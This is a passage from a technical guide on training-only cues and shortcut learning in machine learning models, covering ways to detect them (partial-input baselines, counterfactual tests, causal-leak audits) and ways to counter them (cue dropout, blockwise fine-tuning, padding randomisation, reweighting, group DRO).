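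The comparison is harder to interpret when the model generates its own text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, warns that beginners confuse teacher-forcing accuracy, the share of next tokens a model predicts correctly when given the true earlier tokens, with generation accuracy, the share of answers it gets right on its own. In one run on CLEVR, a set of questions about images of simple shapes, generation accuracy rose from about 78% before reinforcement learning to 100% after about 127 training steps. This quick recovery suggests that the model already had most of the ability.

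A gap between the two measures can also come from small errors that add up over a long answer. One way to tell this apart from a shortcut is to supply the correct opening and let the model continue. If a single revealed token restores the accuracy, as it did in the path-star task, the model had failed at one decision rather than through accumulated errors.

Researchers can compare a diffusion model's predictions under different masking patterns. In Han's calibration test, a self-trained LLaDA overestimated the number of end tokens by a factor of 1.65 with text masked as in decoding and 3.04 with text masked as in training, though the second figure was largely due to a few questions.

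Plotting the loss by position can reveal problems that don't show in the average. A path-star model that guesses among three arms has a loss of 1.10 on the first node and almost zero on the rest. Its average loss is 0.27 on a path with four nodes to predict, but only 0.06 on a path with 19, although the longer path is harder to solve. Padding can also lower the average. If 100 answer tokens have a loss of 2 each and 300 padding tokens have a loss of 0.01 each, the average is 0.51.

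*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) splits the loss in this way to study how reinforcement learning changed a model that solved arithmetic problems. Between training steps 25 and 275, the loss on valid solutions rose by 4.5 per token up to the first arithmetic operator but by only 0.28 per token after it. The model had become much less likely to start these solutions, but could still complete most of them once started. A model that relies on revealed answer tokens could show a similar pattern, although this study involved no training-only cue.

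A very low loss at some position is a reason to check for a training-only cue, but it doesn't prove the model uses one, because some tokens are easy to predict without such a cue. If hiding the cue makes the loss there jump, the prediction depended on the cue.

### Predicting from the cue alone

Another test is to train a separate model that sees only the suspected cue. This test became popular through natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that a simple classifier could often find the right label from the hypothesis alone. They traced this to habits of the paid workers who wrote the hypotheses. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) repeated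 the test on ten datasets.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose the part of the input to keep.
2. Remove everything else from the training and test examples.
3. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.
4. Test it on the reduced test examples.

On SNLI, a standard inference dataset with three labels, their BERT classifier scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone.

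A test that uses a pretrained model has to separate patterns in the data from what the model learned in pretraining. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on the text of four fifths of a visual benchmark's questions and tested it without images on the remaining fifth, repeating this with each fifth held out in turn. They then subtracted the same model's score before fine-tuning. The gain was 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos in which the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2", and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, which tests similar skills with still images.

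On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, fine-tuning lowered the score by only 0.7 points. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the pictures. Its success probably came from pretrained knowledge, since the test had few patterns to learn.

A high score on the cue alone shows that a model could use the cue, but a model given the full input may not use it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) selected SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, they changed a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding it across the Sahara, which made the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true. A model trained on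 both sentences got about 73% of the edited examples right, so it was clearly using the premise, but it scored only 42% on those whose label changed from neutral to implied.

A model that answers correctly with part of the input missing may not be relying on a superficial cue. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options without the question. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The written reasoning of three other models contained both superficial cues and attempts to work out the missing question. When the models made such an attempt and answered correctly, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered wrongly.

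A low score doesn't rule out shortcuts in the data either. Feng and colleagues added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis so that only the two words together revealed the label, and a model that saw both sentences could score 100%. Real data contained a weaker version of this problem. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised BERT's accuracy to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples that had seemed hard.

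This limitation matters for padding because the position of the end token gives almost no information about the word "Paris" by itself, but narrows the choice once the model also has the question. A better test is to train one model with the cue and one without it, both with the full content, and compare their losses on held-out data. This measures whether the cue adds information, which is the first condition in the definition of a training-only cue.

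### Changing the cue

To find out whether a particular model uses a cue, researchers can change the cue and watch the predictions. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) turns this into a measure of shortcut strength. If $f(x_i,s)$ is the model's score for a label when example $i$ has cue value $s$, the strength is

$$\max_{s,s'}\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x_i,s)-f(x_i,s')\bigr]\right|.$$

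In the coin example, switching the cue from tails to heads moves the log-odds by 9.2, while switching the content moves them by 2.8. The average shift can miss a cue that raises the score in some examples and lowers it in others. Moving an end token may have this mixed effect, because the word it favours depends on the rest of the answer. Averaging the absolute size of each shift keeps opposite shifts from cancelling out.

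Researchers can also plant a cue before training. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes training data in which a signal always agrees with the answer and test data in which it no longer does. The shortcut rate is the share of test examples where the model's prediction matches the signal. It is more informative than a drop in accuracy, which shows that a model is wrong but not which rule it followed. Models that wrote out their reasoning in one continuous text often followed the signal. The rate still needs a baseline, because a model that guesses between two answers will match any signal half the time.

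Removing a cue is simpler than replacing it, but the resulting drop in performance reflects both reliance on the cue and the loss of useful information. Retraining without the cue separates the two, as the experiments with trimmed silence showed. Removal can also create inputs unlike anything in training, and a model may fail for that reason alone. The most useful replacement for a training-only cue is whatever will fill its slot at inference, such as mask tokens in a diffusion model or the digit that the model itself has written in an addition model.

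A less invasive test leaves the cue in the input but blocks other positions from attending to it. Liu and colleagues used this test to show that committed end tokens were causing overflow on one problem. The block must cover every layer, because a position that attends to the cue in one layer can pass that information to other positions in later layers. The test also works only if positions exchange information solely through attention.

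### An audit of hidden routes

A left-to-right model should never have access to later tokens, and developers often check this by inspecting its causal mask. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, tested the finished program instead. They call the required property prefix invariance: if two texts share their first $t$ tokens, every layer must produce identical outputs at those positions. Their audit, published in August 2026, works as follows:

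1. Take a random sequence of tokens and make a copy in which only the last token differs.
2. Run the model on both and record the output of every layer.
3. In each layer, find the largest difference at any position before the changed token.
4. Report the first layer where the difference is not zero.

In most correct models the difference is exactly zero, because the computer performs the same arithmetic on the same numbers. The audit identified the right layer in all 192 test cases, which covered eight kinds of leak inserted at three depths in eight public models. Inspecting the attention masks found none of the leaks, because the masks were still correct. Two of the models had no attention masks.

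The next table compares five checks on 96 of these leaks.

| Check | Leaks detected | Layer identified |
|---|---|---|
| Change the last token, compare every layer | 96 | 96 |
| Change the last token, compare only the final predictions | 96 | 0 |
| Trace gradients from earlier outputs to later tokens | 96 | 96 |
| Shuffle the later tokens, compare the loss on earlier ones | 71 | 0 |
| Inspect the attention masks | 0 | 0 |

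Comparing only the final predictions is therefore enough to find out whether a model leaks. Recording every layer helps engineers find the faulty code.

Before the researchers inserted any leaks, all eight models passed, but the test sequences had only 48 tokens. Many state-space models process text in chunks and carry a state from each chunk to the next. The code that carries the state never runs when a sequence fits into one chunk. Kim, Hong and colleagues therefore read six versions of that code in Transformers, Hugging Face's model library. Two of them, for the hybrid models Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, differed from the reference version, and the researchers predicted that both would leak.

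Tests with longer sequences confirmed the prediction. In Zamba2, which uses chunks of 256 tokens, changing the token at position 400 altered predictions from position 256 onwards by up to 0.0112. Nemotron-H, which uses chunks of 128, showed no difference for sequences of up to 128 tokens but a difference of 0.74 for sequences of 192. The tests confirmed no leak in the other four versions.

The fault was a sum over the wrong index. Let $s_j$ be the state that chunk $j$ contributes and $D_{ij}$ the share of it that survives until chunk $i$. These shares form a triangular table, because only chunks with $j \le i$ can contribute to chunk $i$. In simplified form, the correct calculation adds along a row of the table:

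$$\text{state for chunk } i = \sum_{j \le i} D_{ij}\,s_j.$$

The faulty code added down the columns, so the result for chunk $j$ included $D_{ij}$ for later chunks $i$, and those values depend on the later text. The first chunk was unaffected because it always starts from a zero state. Replacing three lines with the reference version cut Zamba2's deviation from 0.0112 to exactly zero, and the same patch fixed Nemotron-H. A Zamba2 model with random weights also leaked from position 256, so the fault did not depend on training.

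Such an audit can mislead in two ways. Three Falcon-H1 models had loaded incorrectly and gave the same output for different inputs, so the audit found no leak. The researchers now accept a clean result only if the audit also detects a deliberately inserted leak in the same loaded model, but they could not run this check on every model in the longer tests. Two other models showed differences of about 0.00001. To see whether these were real, the researchers varied the size of the change to the later token. Zamba2's deviation grew by a factor of about 300 as the change grew, while the deviations in the other two models did not change, as expected of rounding noise.

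The leak affects the library's standard code, which runs when faster optional code is not installed. The researchers could not test the faster code. Their audit shows only that information can reach earlier positions; a model may never have learned to use that information.

Rounding can also leak information about later tokens, as happened in MatX's faulty model. To save time, some chips store numbers in groups of 32 that share one scale. In one step of attention, each group spans 32 consecutive tokens. *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future* (Patel, Jain and Bhalla, 2026) gives an example in an 8-bit format. An earlier token has the value $2^{-20}$, about one millionth, which the format stores exactly when all other values in the group are zero. If a later token's value in that group changes from 0 to 1, the shared scale must grow, and the earlier value rounds to zero. The later token therefore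 changes the earlier value even though the mask still gives the later token no weight.

Patel and colleagues tested released Qwen3 models by multiplying the values at later positions by 1,024 and keeping everything else the same. Predictions changed at every earlier position that shared a group with the altered ones. They also compared predictions from a full text with predictions from its opening alone. In the 4-billion-parameter model with 32,768-token texts, the most likely next token differed in 0.416% of cases, compared with 0.015% for ordinary 16-bit attention. The second figure isn't zero because a change in text length can change the rounding even in a correct program.

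Models seem to vary in whether they learn to exploit such a leak. MatX's model used a 4-bit format, and its training loss began to improve "suspiciously fast". But the leak gave no visible advantage when Patel and colleagues trained a model on 5 billion tokens with the leaky 8-bit format. Its validation loss was 3.0150, slightly worse than the 3.0129 with their corrected version.

### Searching for unsuspected cues

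Most of these tests require someone to suspect a cue first. Attribution methods can suggest candidates by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested such methods by planting shortcuts in text classifiers, and found that some of the most popular settings did poorly even on simple shortcuts. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) proposes scores based on the attention heads that respond to shortcuts. Neither approach can identify padding as a cue if it scores only the words of a text.

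Researchers can also search with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features that can then be described in words. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports an accidental discovery in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. A feature that responded mainly to punctuation ranked a random text of one kind above a random text of the other 82% of the time, because ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. A plain logistic regression on the same activity also pointed to punctuation, so the autoencoder was not essential.

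*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested the approach on texts with planted correlations. The sparse autoencoder features recovered the correlations, while a language model that read the texts in batches found them inconsistently.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes the most complete automated search. A language model reads unlabelled examples and writes candidate cues as short programs, such as a test for negation in the hypothesis. The pipeline keeps the cues that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits the cue out of each text while preserving the meaning, and the pipeline checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

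| Task | Classifier | Cues tested | Cues the classifier used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| Natural language inference | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| Toxic comments | BERT and RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| Short film reviews | BERT | 5 | 0 |
| Long film reviews | BERT | 8 | 0 |

The zeros make sense because the candidate cues in the film reviews were sentiment words, and replacing one with a synonym should not change the prediction. In the natural language inference data, one cue was "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Neither classifier used this cue, although it was strongly linked to the label.

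These figures measure how many of the proposed cues were real, not how many cues the search missed. The toxic comments give some idea of the number missed, because the dataset's creators had labelled mentions of eight identity groups. Without seeing those labels, the search found cues for six of the groups and missed "male" and "female". A simpler search for words associated with each label found cues for none of the eight.

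Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method cannot find a cue that no short program can express, such as a writing style. The method would also miss padding, even though a program could easily count it, because the search reads the original text, before software adds the padding. To find such a cue, the search would have to run on the exact arrays that enter the model.

Candidate measurements can be simple. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) describes checking whether the marks from an automatic speaking test correlate with word count, speaking rate or the duration of silence, all of which researchers can compute without examining the model's internals. For a text model, the equivalents would be the number of padding tokens and the position of the first end token. A correlation doesn't prove reliance, since better speakers may well say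 more, so the next step is to change the measured quantity and see whether the output changes too.

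## Hiding the cue during training

To prevent a model from depending on a training-only cue, developers can remove the cue from every training example, remove it from some examples at random (cue dropout), or replace it with a value that carries no information.

In the coin example, the content matches the result 80% of the time and the cue matches it 99% of the time. Suppose the developer hides the cue in a random half of the training examples and puts a "missing" marker in its slot. The best predictor then follows the cue when it is present and uses the content alone when the marker is present, which gives 80% accuracy on marked inputs. Hiding the cue also makes the content more useful to learn. Learning it lowers the average loss by about 0.10, compared with 0.008 if the cue is always present and 0.19 if it never is.

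Hiding the cue helps only if the software also supplies the marker at inference. If the slot is stuck at "heads", the model treats that as a real cue and always answers heads, as it would without the dropout.

A developer who cannot control the slot can replace the cue with a fresh coin toss and leave the replacement unmarked. Doing this in half of the examples makes the slot match the result only 74.5% of the time, so the content becomes the better predictor and the model always follows it. Replacing slightly more than 39% of the cues would be enough, but the model no longer gains any accuracy from a true cue.

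| Training | True cue at inference | "Missing" marker | Stuck at "heads" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue always shown | 99% | never trained | 50% |
| Cue hidden half the time, with a marker | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Cue replaced half the time by a random toss | 80% | never trained | 80% |
| Slot deleted | 80% | 80% | 80% |

### Word dropout and past-motion dropout

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, used cue dropout on a model in which an encoder compressed a sentence into a list of numbers and a decoder rebuilt the sentence from that list. They wanted the list to capture properties of the whole sentence, such as its topic and style. But under teacher forcing the decoder also received the true earlier words, and it usually learned to predict from those rather than from the list. They therefore replaced a random share of the earlier words with a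 token for unknown words, a technique called word dropout.

Hiding more words made the decoder take more information from the list, but it also raised the model's overall loss somewhat. Hiding all the earlier words raised the test loss of an ordinary language model from 100 to 135, and that of the model with the list from 101 to 125. The list therefore made up for part of what was missing, but the sentences were no longer grammatical. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) adds that hiding a moderate share of the words can lower the loss in rebuilding sentences, because it smooths the model's predictions.

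In imitation learning for driving, the cue is the car's own past motion. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) gives the example of a model that learns to stop at a stop sign only if the car has already begun to slow down, so it never stops when it drives itself. The developers removed all past positions from half of the training examples, leaving only the current position. In 20 simulated scenes, their final model behaved correctly both with the stop sign and without it. But every version they tested used this past-motion dropout, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

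Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the effect directly in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*. They trained a planner, the software that chooses a car's path, on human driving and then tested it in a simulator. The open-loop score in the table measures how closely its planned paths matched the recorded ones. The closed-loop scores rate its driving when it controlled the car, both in ordinary scenes and in scenes that a strong rule-based planner had handled poorly. All scores run from 0 to 100.

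| What the planner received about its own car | Open-loop | Closed-loop | Closed-loop, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.3 | 61.0 | 52.0 |
| Current position and heading only | 81.1 | 86.0 | 68.4 |
| The same plus speed, acceleration and steering angle | 88.6 | 83.2 | 67.6 |
| The same, with those three hidden at random in training | 87.1 | 86.5 | 72.7 |

The planner that received past motion matched the recordings best but drove worst. Even without past motion, the planner relied too heavily on the car's current movement. In one left turn, increasing the steering angle in its input sent the planned path off the road.

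When the other cars followed their recorded paths, cue dropout worked slightly better than permanent removal in ordinary scenes and clearly better in hard ones. When the other cars reacted to the planner, permanent removal did slightly better in the hard scenes, with 63.1 against 61.7. Cue dropout also kept most of the open-loop score, which suggests that the planner still used speed and steering.

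Developers of driving models still use the technique. *CoPlanner* (2025) describes training a model with one of its inputs, a short-term part of the planned path, hidden at a rate of 50%.

### Masking the later blocks

Masked diffusion training already hides padding at random, but it rarely hides all of it, whereas block decoding starts every block with everything after it masked. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Blockwise SFT for Diffusion Language Models*, changed the training to match. Each step of their method, published in August 2025, works as follows:

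1. Split the answer into blocks of equal size and pick one at random.
2. Leave the prompt and all earlier blocks visible.
3. Draw a masking rate between 0 and 1 and mask the tokens of the chosen block at that rate.
4. Mask every token in the later blocks.
5. Compute the loss only on the chosen block.

They also prove a limit on how far the average gradient of ordinary training can differ from the gradient for the task that the model faces at inference. For a block with $m$ answer tokens before it and $n$ after it, and a masking rate of $t$, the difference is at most

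$$L_{\text{pre}}\left(1-(1-t)^m\right) + L_{\text{suf}}\left(1-t^n\right).$$

The first bracket is the probability that ordinary training hides at least one earlier token, and the second is the probability that it reveals at least one later token. The constants $L_{\text{pre}}$ and $L_{\text{suf}}$ limit how much each mismatch can change the gradient. With a masking rate of 0.5 and 32 tokens on either side, both probabilities are practically 1. The full expression is only an upper limit, so the actual difference could be much smaller.

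Sun and colleagues measured the practical effect by fine-tuning the released LLaDA on maths problems with worked solutions. They gave every method the same number of training updates and decoded answers of up to 128 tokens in blocks of 32.

| Fine-tuning method | GSM8K | 500 problems from MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 31.7% |
| Ordinary random masking | 67.7% | 29.6% |
| Best of four other methods | 70.8% | 32.6% |
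| Blockwise SFT | 76.0% | 34.2% |

Blockwise SFT did best even though it computed the loss on fewer tokens per update. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained and decoded with blocks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens in every combination. Accuracy was highest when the training and decoding block sizes matched and fell as the difference between them grew, so the gain doesn't come from one particularly good block size.

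Sun and colleagues tested the cue itself in a "leaky suffix" experiment. They masked each later token only with a fixed probability, leaving some of the later text visible, and kept the rest of the method the same. Accuracy on both benchmarks fell sharply as more of the later text was left visible. With all of it visible, the method did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. They plot these results without listing the values.

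The loss never covered the later tokens in any version of this experiment. They still harmed training because the model could attend to them while predicting the chosen block. A loss mask therefore can't hide this kind of cue, so the developer has to change the input or block attention to the cue.

The experiment doesn't isolate padding, because the later tokens also include the rest of the worked solution. If a hidden step is "5 − 3 = 2", a later line may well mention the 2. Most of the harm could come from copying such results, and little from the length of the answer.

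### Rows that give away the length

Even complete masking leaves a row's length visible, and if every training row ends where its answer ends, that length reveals the answer's length.

An experiment in lip reading shows how much this can matter. In *Diffusion Large Language Models for Visual Speech Recognition* (May 2026), Yeo, Kim and colleagues adapted Dream to transcribe silent videos of people speaking. They worried that padding would dominate the loss, so they split training into two stages. In the first, each row contained only the transcript and one end token. In the second, much shorter stage, they padded every row to 32 positions, and the model had to predict the padding too.

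The table gives the word error rate for the better of their two video encoders. The rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, so it can exceed 100%.

| | Correct length supplied | Canvas of 32, length unknown |
|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 17.8% | 275.0% |
| After both stages | 17.7% | 20.5% |

In the first stage, the row always had exactly as many positions as the transcript and end token needed, so the model learned to choose words for a known length and didn't have to work out the length from the video. A fixed canvas of 32 positions then indicates a transcript of 31 tokens for every video. An error rate of 275% means the model produced far more words than the speakers did.

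The second stage gave every example the same row length, so row length no longer carried any information. Visible padding could still reveal the transcript's length in partly masked rows, but the error rate shows that the model had learned to end its transcripts. No model in the comparison was trained on padded rows from the beginning, so we can't tell whether leaving out the padding at first helped.

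Yeo and colleagues also supplied the missing length at inference, using a small separate network that estimates it from the video. On their main test set, the estimate was within three tokens of the true length more than 99% of the time. The program writes a transcript for each of seven lengths around the estimate, with the end token and padding already in place, and keeps the most plausible one. This lowered the error rate from 20.5% to 19.4%, but decoding took about six times as long. The method suits lip reading because longer videos generally contain more words, while a chatbot has no such clue to the length of its answer.

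### Random amounts of padding

Another option is to vary the amount of padding so that row length is a weaker cue to the answer. Yu, Ma and Wang (2025) did this in *Dimple* for a diffusion model that answers questions about images. They replaced the end token of each training answer with a random number of padding tokens to make the model less sensitive to canvas size.

The paper's formula draws a random number larger than the answer's length. The upper limit is the next power of two for short answers and the next multiple of 16 for longer ones. For an answer of 20 tokens, the number lies between 21 and 32. The paper calls it the number of padding tokens, but the range makes more sense as the total length of the row. In that case, the row length still roughly indicates the answer's length, since a row of 30 positions could hold an answer of 16 to 29 tokens.

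Yu and colleagues did not test the random padding separately, but another of their experiments suggests that it is not enough by itself. They compared Dimple, which trained as a left-to-right model before its diffusion training, with a version that used diffusion throughout. Both versions presumably had random padding, since Yu and colleagues describe it as part of their diffusion training in general. On questions about charts, the diffusion-only version's accuracy fell from 42.7% with 8 positions to 8.6% with 32, while Dimple's stayed fairly stable. The diffusion-only version tended to fill the extra positions with words even after giving the right answer, the opposite of end-token overflow.

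Other developers vary or limit the padding in different ways:

- *DreamOn* (2026) describes a model that fills gaps in computer code. In training, each gap ends with between 0 and 64 special "delete" tokens, which teach the model to remove positions that it doesn't need.
- *Dream-Coder 7B* (2025) describes cutting each training answer to the length of another answer chosen at random from the same batch. This reduces the padding, but it also removes the ends of many longer answers. The developers combined it with a penalty on padding at inference and report that the two together made answer lengths more stable.
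- *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on many padding tokens per example made a model stop too early. Its developers used none during reinforcement learning, which they say worked well.

Random padding can also solve the reverse problem, in which padding is absent from training but present at inference. *Block Transformer* (Ho, Bae and colleagues, 2024) presents a left-to-right model, designed for speed, that reads text in blocks of four tokens. A ten-token prompt therefore needs two padding tokens to fill its last block, and the model can't ignore them because it merges each block into a single input. In pretraining, long stretches of text fill the blocks without gaps, so without random padding the model would first encounter such padding at inference.

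Ho and colleagues added a random number of padding tokens, from zero to three, before each training document. Without this padding, performance dropped considerably on some tasks, including one in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. They introduced the padding only after their main experiments, so their largest models were trained without it, and they suspect that this lowered some of those models' scores.

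### Costs

Hiding a cue during training lowers accuracy if the model will have that information at inference. Sun and colleagues tested this by also masking some of the text before the chosen block, which a block decoder always has at inference. Accuracy fell as they masked more of it.

In driving, the car's past motion can be both a shortcut and a useful source of information. Cheng and colleagues concluded that planners don't need it, but also noted that a planner given only the car's position and heading can't tell how the car is moving. *GAD-Generative Learning for HD Map-Free Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that a planner without driving history failed in scenes with turns. Still, a target speed mattered more for the planner's closed-loop driving than the history did.

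Whether dropout helps can also depend on the training method. In *CarPlanner* (2025), randomly hiding the car's past positions and current speed raised the closed-loop score of an imitation-trained planner from 91.5 to 92.7, but lowered the score of a planner trained by reinforcement learning from 94.1 to 89.5. *CarPlanner* suggests that rewards for good driving already discourage the planner from copying its past motion, so hiding that motion mainly made it harder to estimate during training how well each action would turn out.

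Removing a cue also makes the training task harder, sometimes too hard to learn, as happened with teacherless training on the larger path-star graphs. Cue dropout is a compromise because the examples that keep the cue remain easy. Developers can instead remove the cue late in training, as MeCo does with web addresses in its final phase. This keeps the early stages easier, but it works only if the model has learned the content before the cue is removed, and gradient starvation can prevent that.

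## Reweighting the training examples

A developer can also leave the cue in the inputs and change how much each training example counts in the loss. If the developer gives more weight to examples where the cue points to the wrong answer, following the cue no longer lowers the loss.

### Weights that cancel the cue

Suppose each example with target $y$ and cue $c$ gets the weight

$$w(y,c) = \frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y,c)}.$$

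Multiplying a combination's frequency, $P(y,c)$, by this weight gives $P(y)P(c)$, the frequency it would have if target and cue were independent. The cue by itself therefore carries no information about the target in the weighted data.

In the coin example, the cue is right 99% of the time and heads and tails are equally common. The two combinations in which the cue matches the coin each have a frequency of 0.495, and the other two each have a frequency of 0.005. If the cue and the coin were independent, all four frequencies would be 0.25.

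| | Examples out of 10,000 | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees with the result | 9,900 | 0.505 | 5,000 |
| Cue disagrees | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |

The best predictor for the weighted data uses only the content. It is right 80% of the time whatever fills the cue's slot, even if the slot always contains "heads".

The price is that half of the total weight now rests on 100 examples. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size,

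$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is 396 here. An average over the 10,000 weighted examples is roughly as noisy as a plain average over 396. With a cue that is right 90% of the time the figure would be 3,600, and with one that is right 99.9% of the time it would be 40.

These weights work in the coin example because content and cue are independent once the result is known. With padding, however, the position of the first end token is informative mainly in combination with the question, so the weights would all be close to 1 and have almost no effect. Better weights would have to compare answers of different lengths to the same question, but most training sets contain only one answer per question.

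### Why counterexamples must exist

If the cue always predicts the correct label, the training data contain no examples where the two disagree, and reweighting cannot create any. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* rules out this case by explicitly assuming that every value of the cue occurs with every label.

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, tested a case without counterexamples. They fine-tuned a language model with 500 million parameters on film reviews, placing a marker in front of every negative review and no positive one. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on test data balanced between the groups from about 87% to about 51%. Their remedy splits the change in the model's parameters into components and removes the smaller ones. On a dataset of toxic comments, this cut the accuracy gap between groups by up to a factor of five while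 lowering accuracy by less than two points. On the film reviews, it helped only by undoing the fine-tuning.

For a training-only cue, an example can also serve as a counterexample if the cue's position contains what it will contain at inference. Masked diffusion training produces such examples when it masks all the padding. With 300 padded positions, this happens in about one draw in 301, and a developer can make it more frequent by raising the masking rate. *Tuning the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes training with a rate drawn from an adjustable range. If the range were 0.99 to 1, about 32% of draws would mask all the padding. Each draw would have a fresh random mask, so the developer would not have to reuse a few stored examples.

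But these draws would still hide nearly the whole answer, so they would mostly prepare the model for the first steps of generation. To prepare it for later steps, the developer has to mask the later positions separately, as Blockwise SFT does.

Reweighting can't remove a shortcut that comes from teacher forcing, because every training example contains the cue. The model always sees the true earlier tokens when it predicts a later one, and in the path-star task, using them to look up the next token always gives the right answer. The developer has to change the inputs or the targets instead.

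### Weighting groups of examples

Many methods group the training examples by label and cue. Researchers judge these methods by worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. In the Waterbirds dataset, the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training images.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

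$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right].$$

Their algorithm gives each group $g$ a share $q_g$ and repeats three steps:

1. Draw an example from one of the groups and compute its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply that group's share by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small constant, and rescale all shares to add up to 1.
3. Update the model with the example's gradient multiplied by the group's share.

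Suppose two groups start with equal shares and have constant losses of 2 and 0.1. With $\eta = 0.01$, after 100 draws from each group, the shares are 87% and 13%. As the model improves on the harder group, the shares shift back.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by using a first model's mistakes:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of steps.
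2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Copy each of these examples a fixed number of times into the training set.
4. Train a new model on the enlarged set.

On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. That group made up 19.1% of its mistakes but 1.2% of the training set. Replacing each mistake with a random example from the same group barely changed the final accuracy, so the accuracy depended mainly on which groups gained weight. If the cue always matched the label in training, a first model that relied on it would make no mistakes to copy.

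Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a network's last layer to find out what the network had learned, but this retraining is also a remedy for shortcut learning. They fitted the new layer to a small balanced dataset containing every available example from the smallest group and an equal number from each other group. They repeated this with ten different draws and averaged the resulting layers. With this method, the main training set needs no counterexamples to the shortcut, provided that the small dataset has some and the earlier layers have learned the content.

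They compared worst-group accuracy on four standard datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities, few of whom are blond men. MultiNLI is the sentence-pair dataset from their BERT experiment, where negation words are the cue. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
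|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Training on a balanced subset | Training and validation data | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | not reported |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| New last layer | Validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

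These results date from 2019 to 2022 and come from image classifiers and BERT. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Training alongside a model of the cue

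Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, reduce reliance on a cue without sorting examples into groups. They first train a bias-only model, which predicts the label from the cue. They then train the main model as part of a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities:

$$\hat p(y) \propto p(y)\,b(y).$$

Here $p$ is the main model's prediction and $b$ is the bias-only model's. The loss depends on $\hat p$, but training updates only the main model, which is used alone at inference.

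In the coin example, $b$ assigns 99% probability to the side that the cue indicates. If the main model starts at 50:50, the remaining error is 0.01 when the cue is right and 0.99 when it is wrong. An example where the cue is wrong therefore has 99 times as much influence on the first update as one where it is right, the same ratio as between the weights of 50 and 0.505. The cue still removes most of the error, as in gradient starvation, but through a model that the developer later discards. If the cue were always right, the main model would have almost no error left to learn from.

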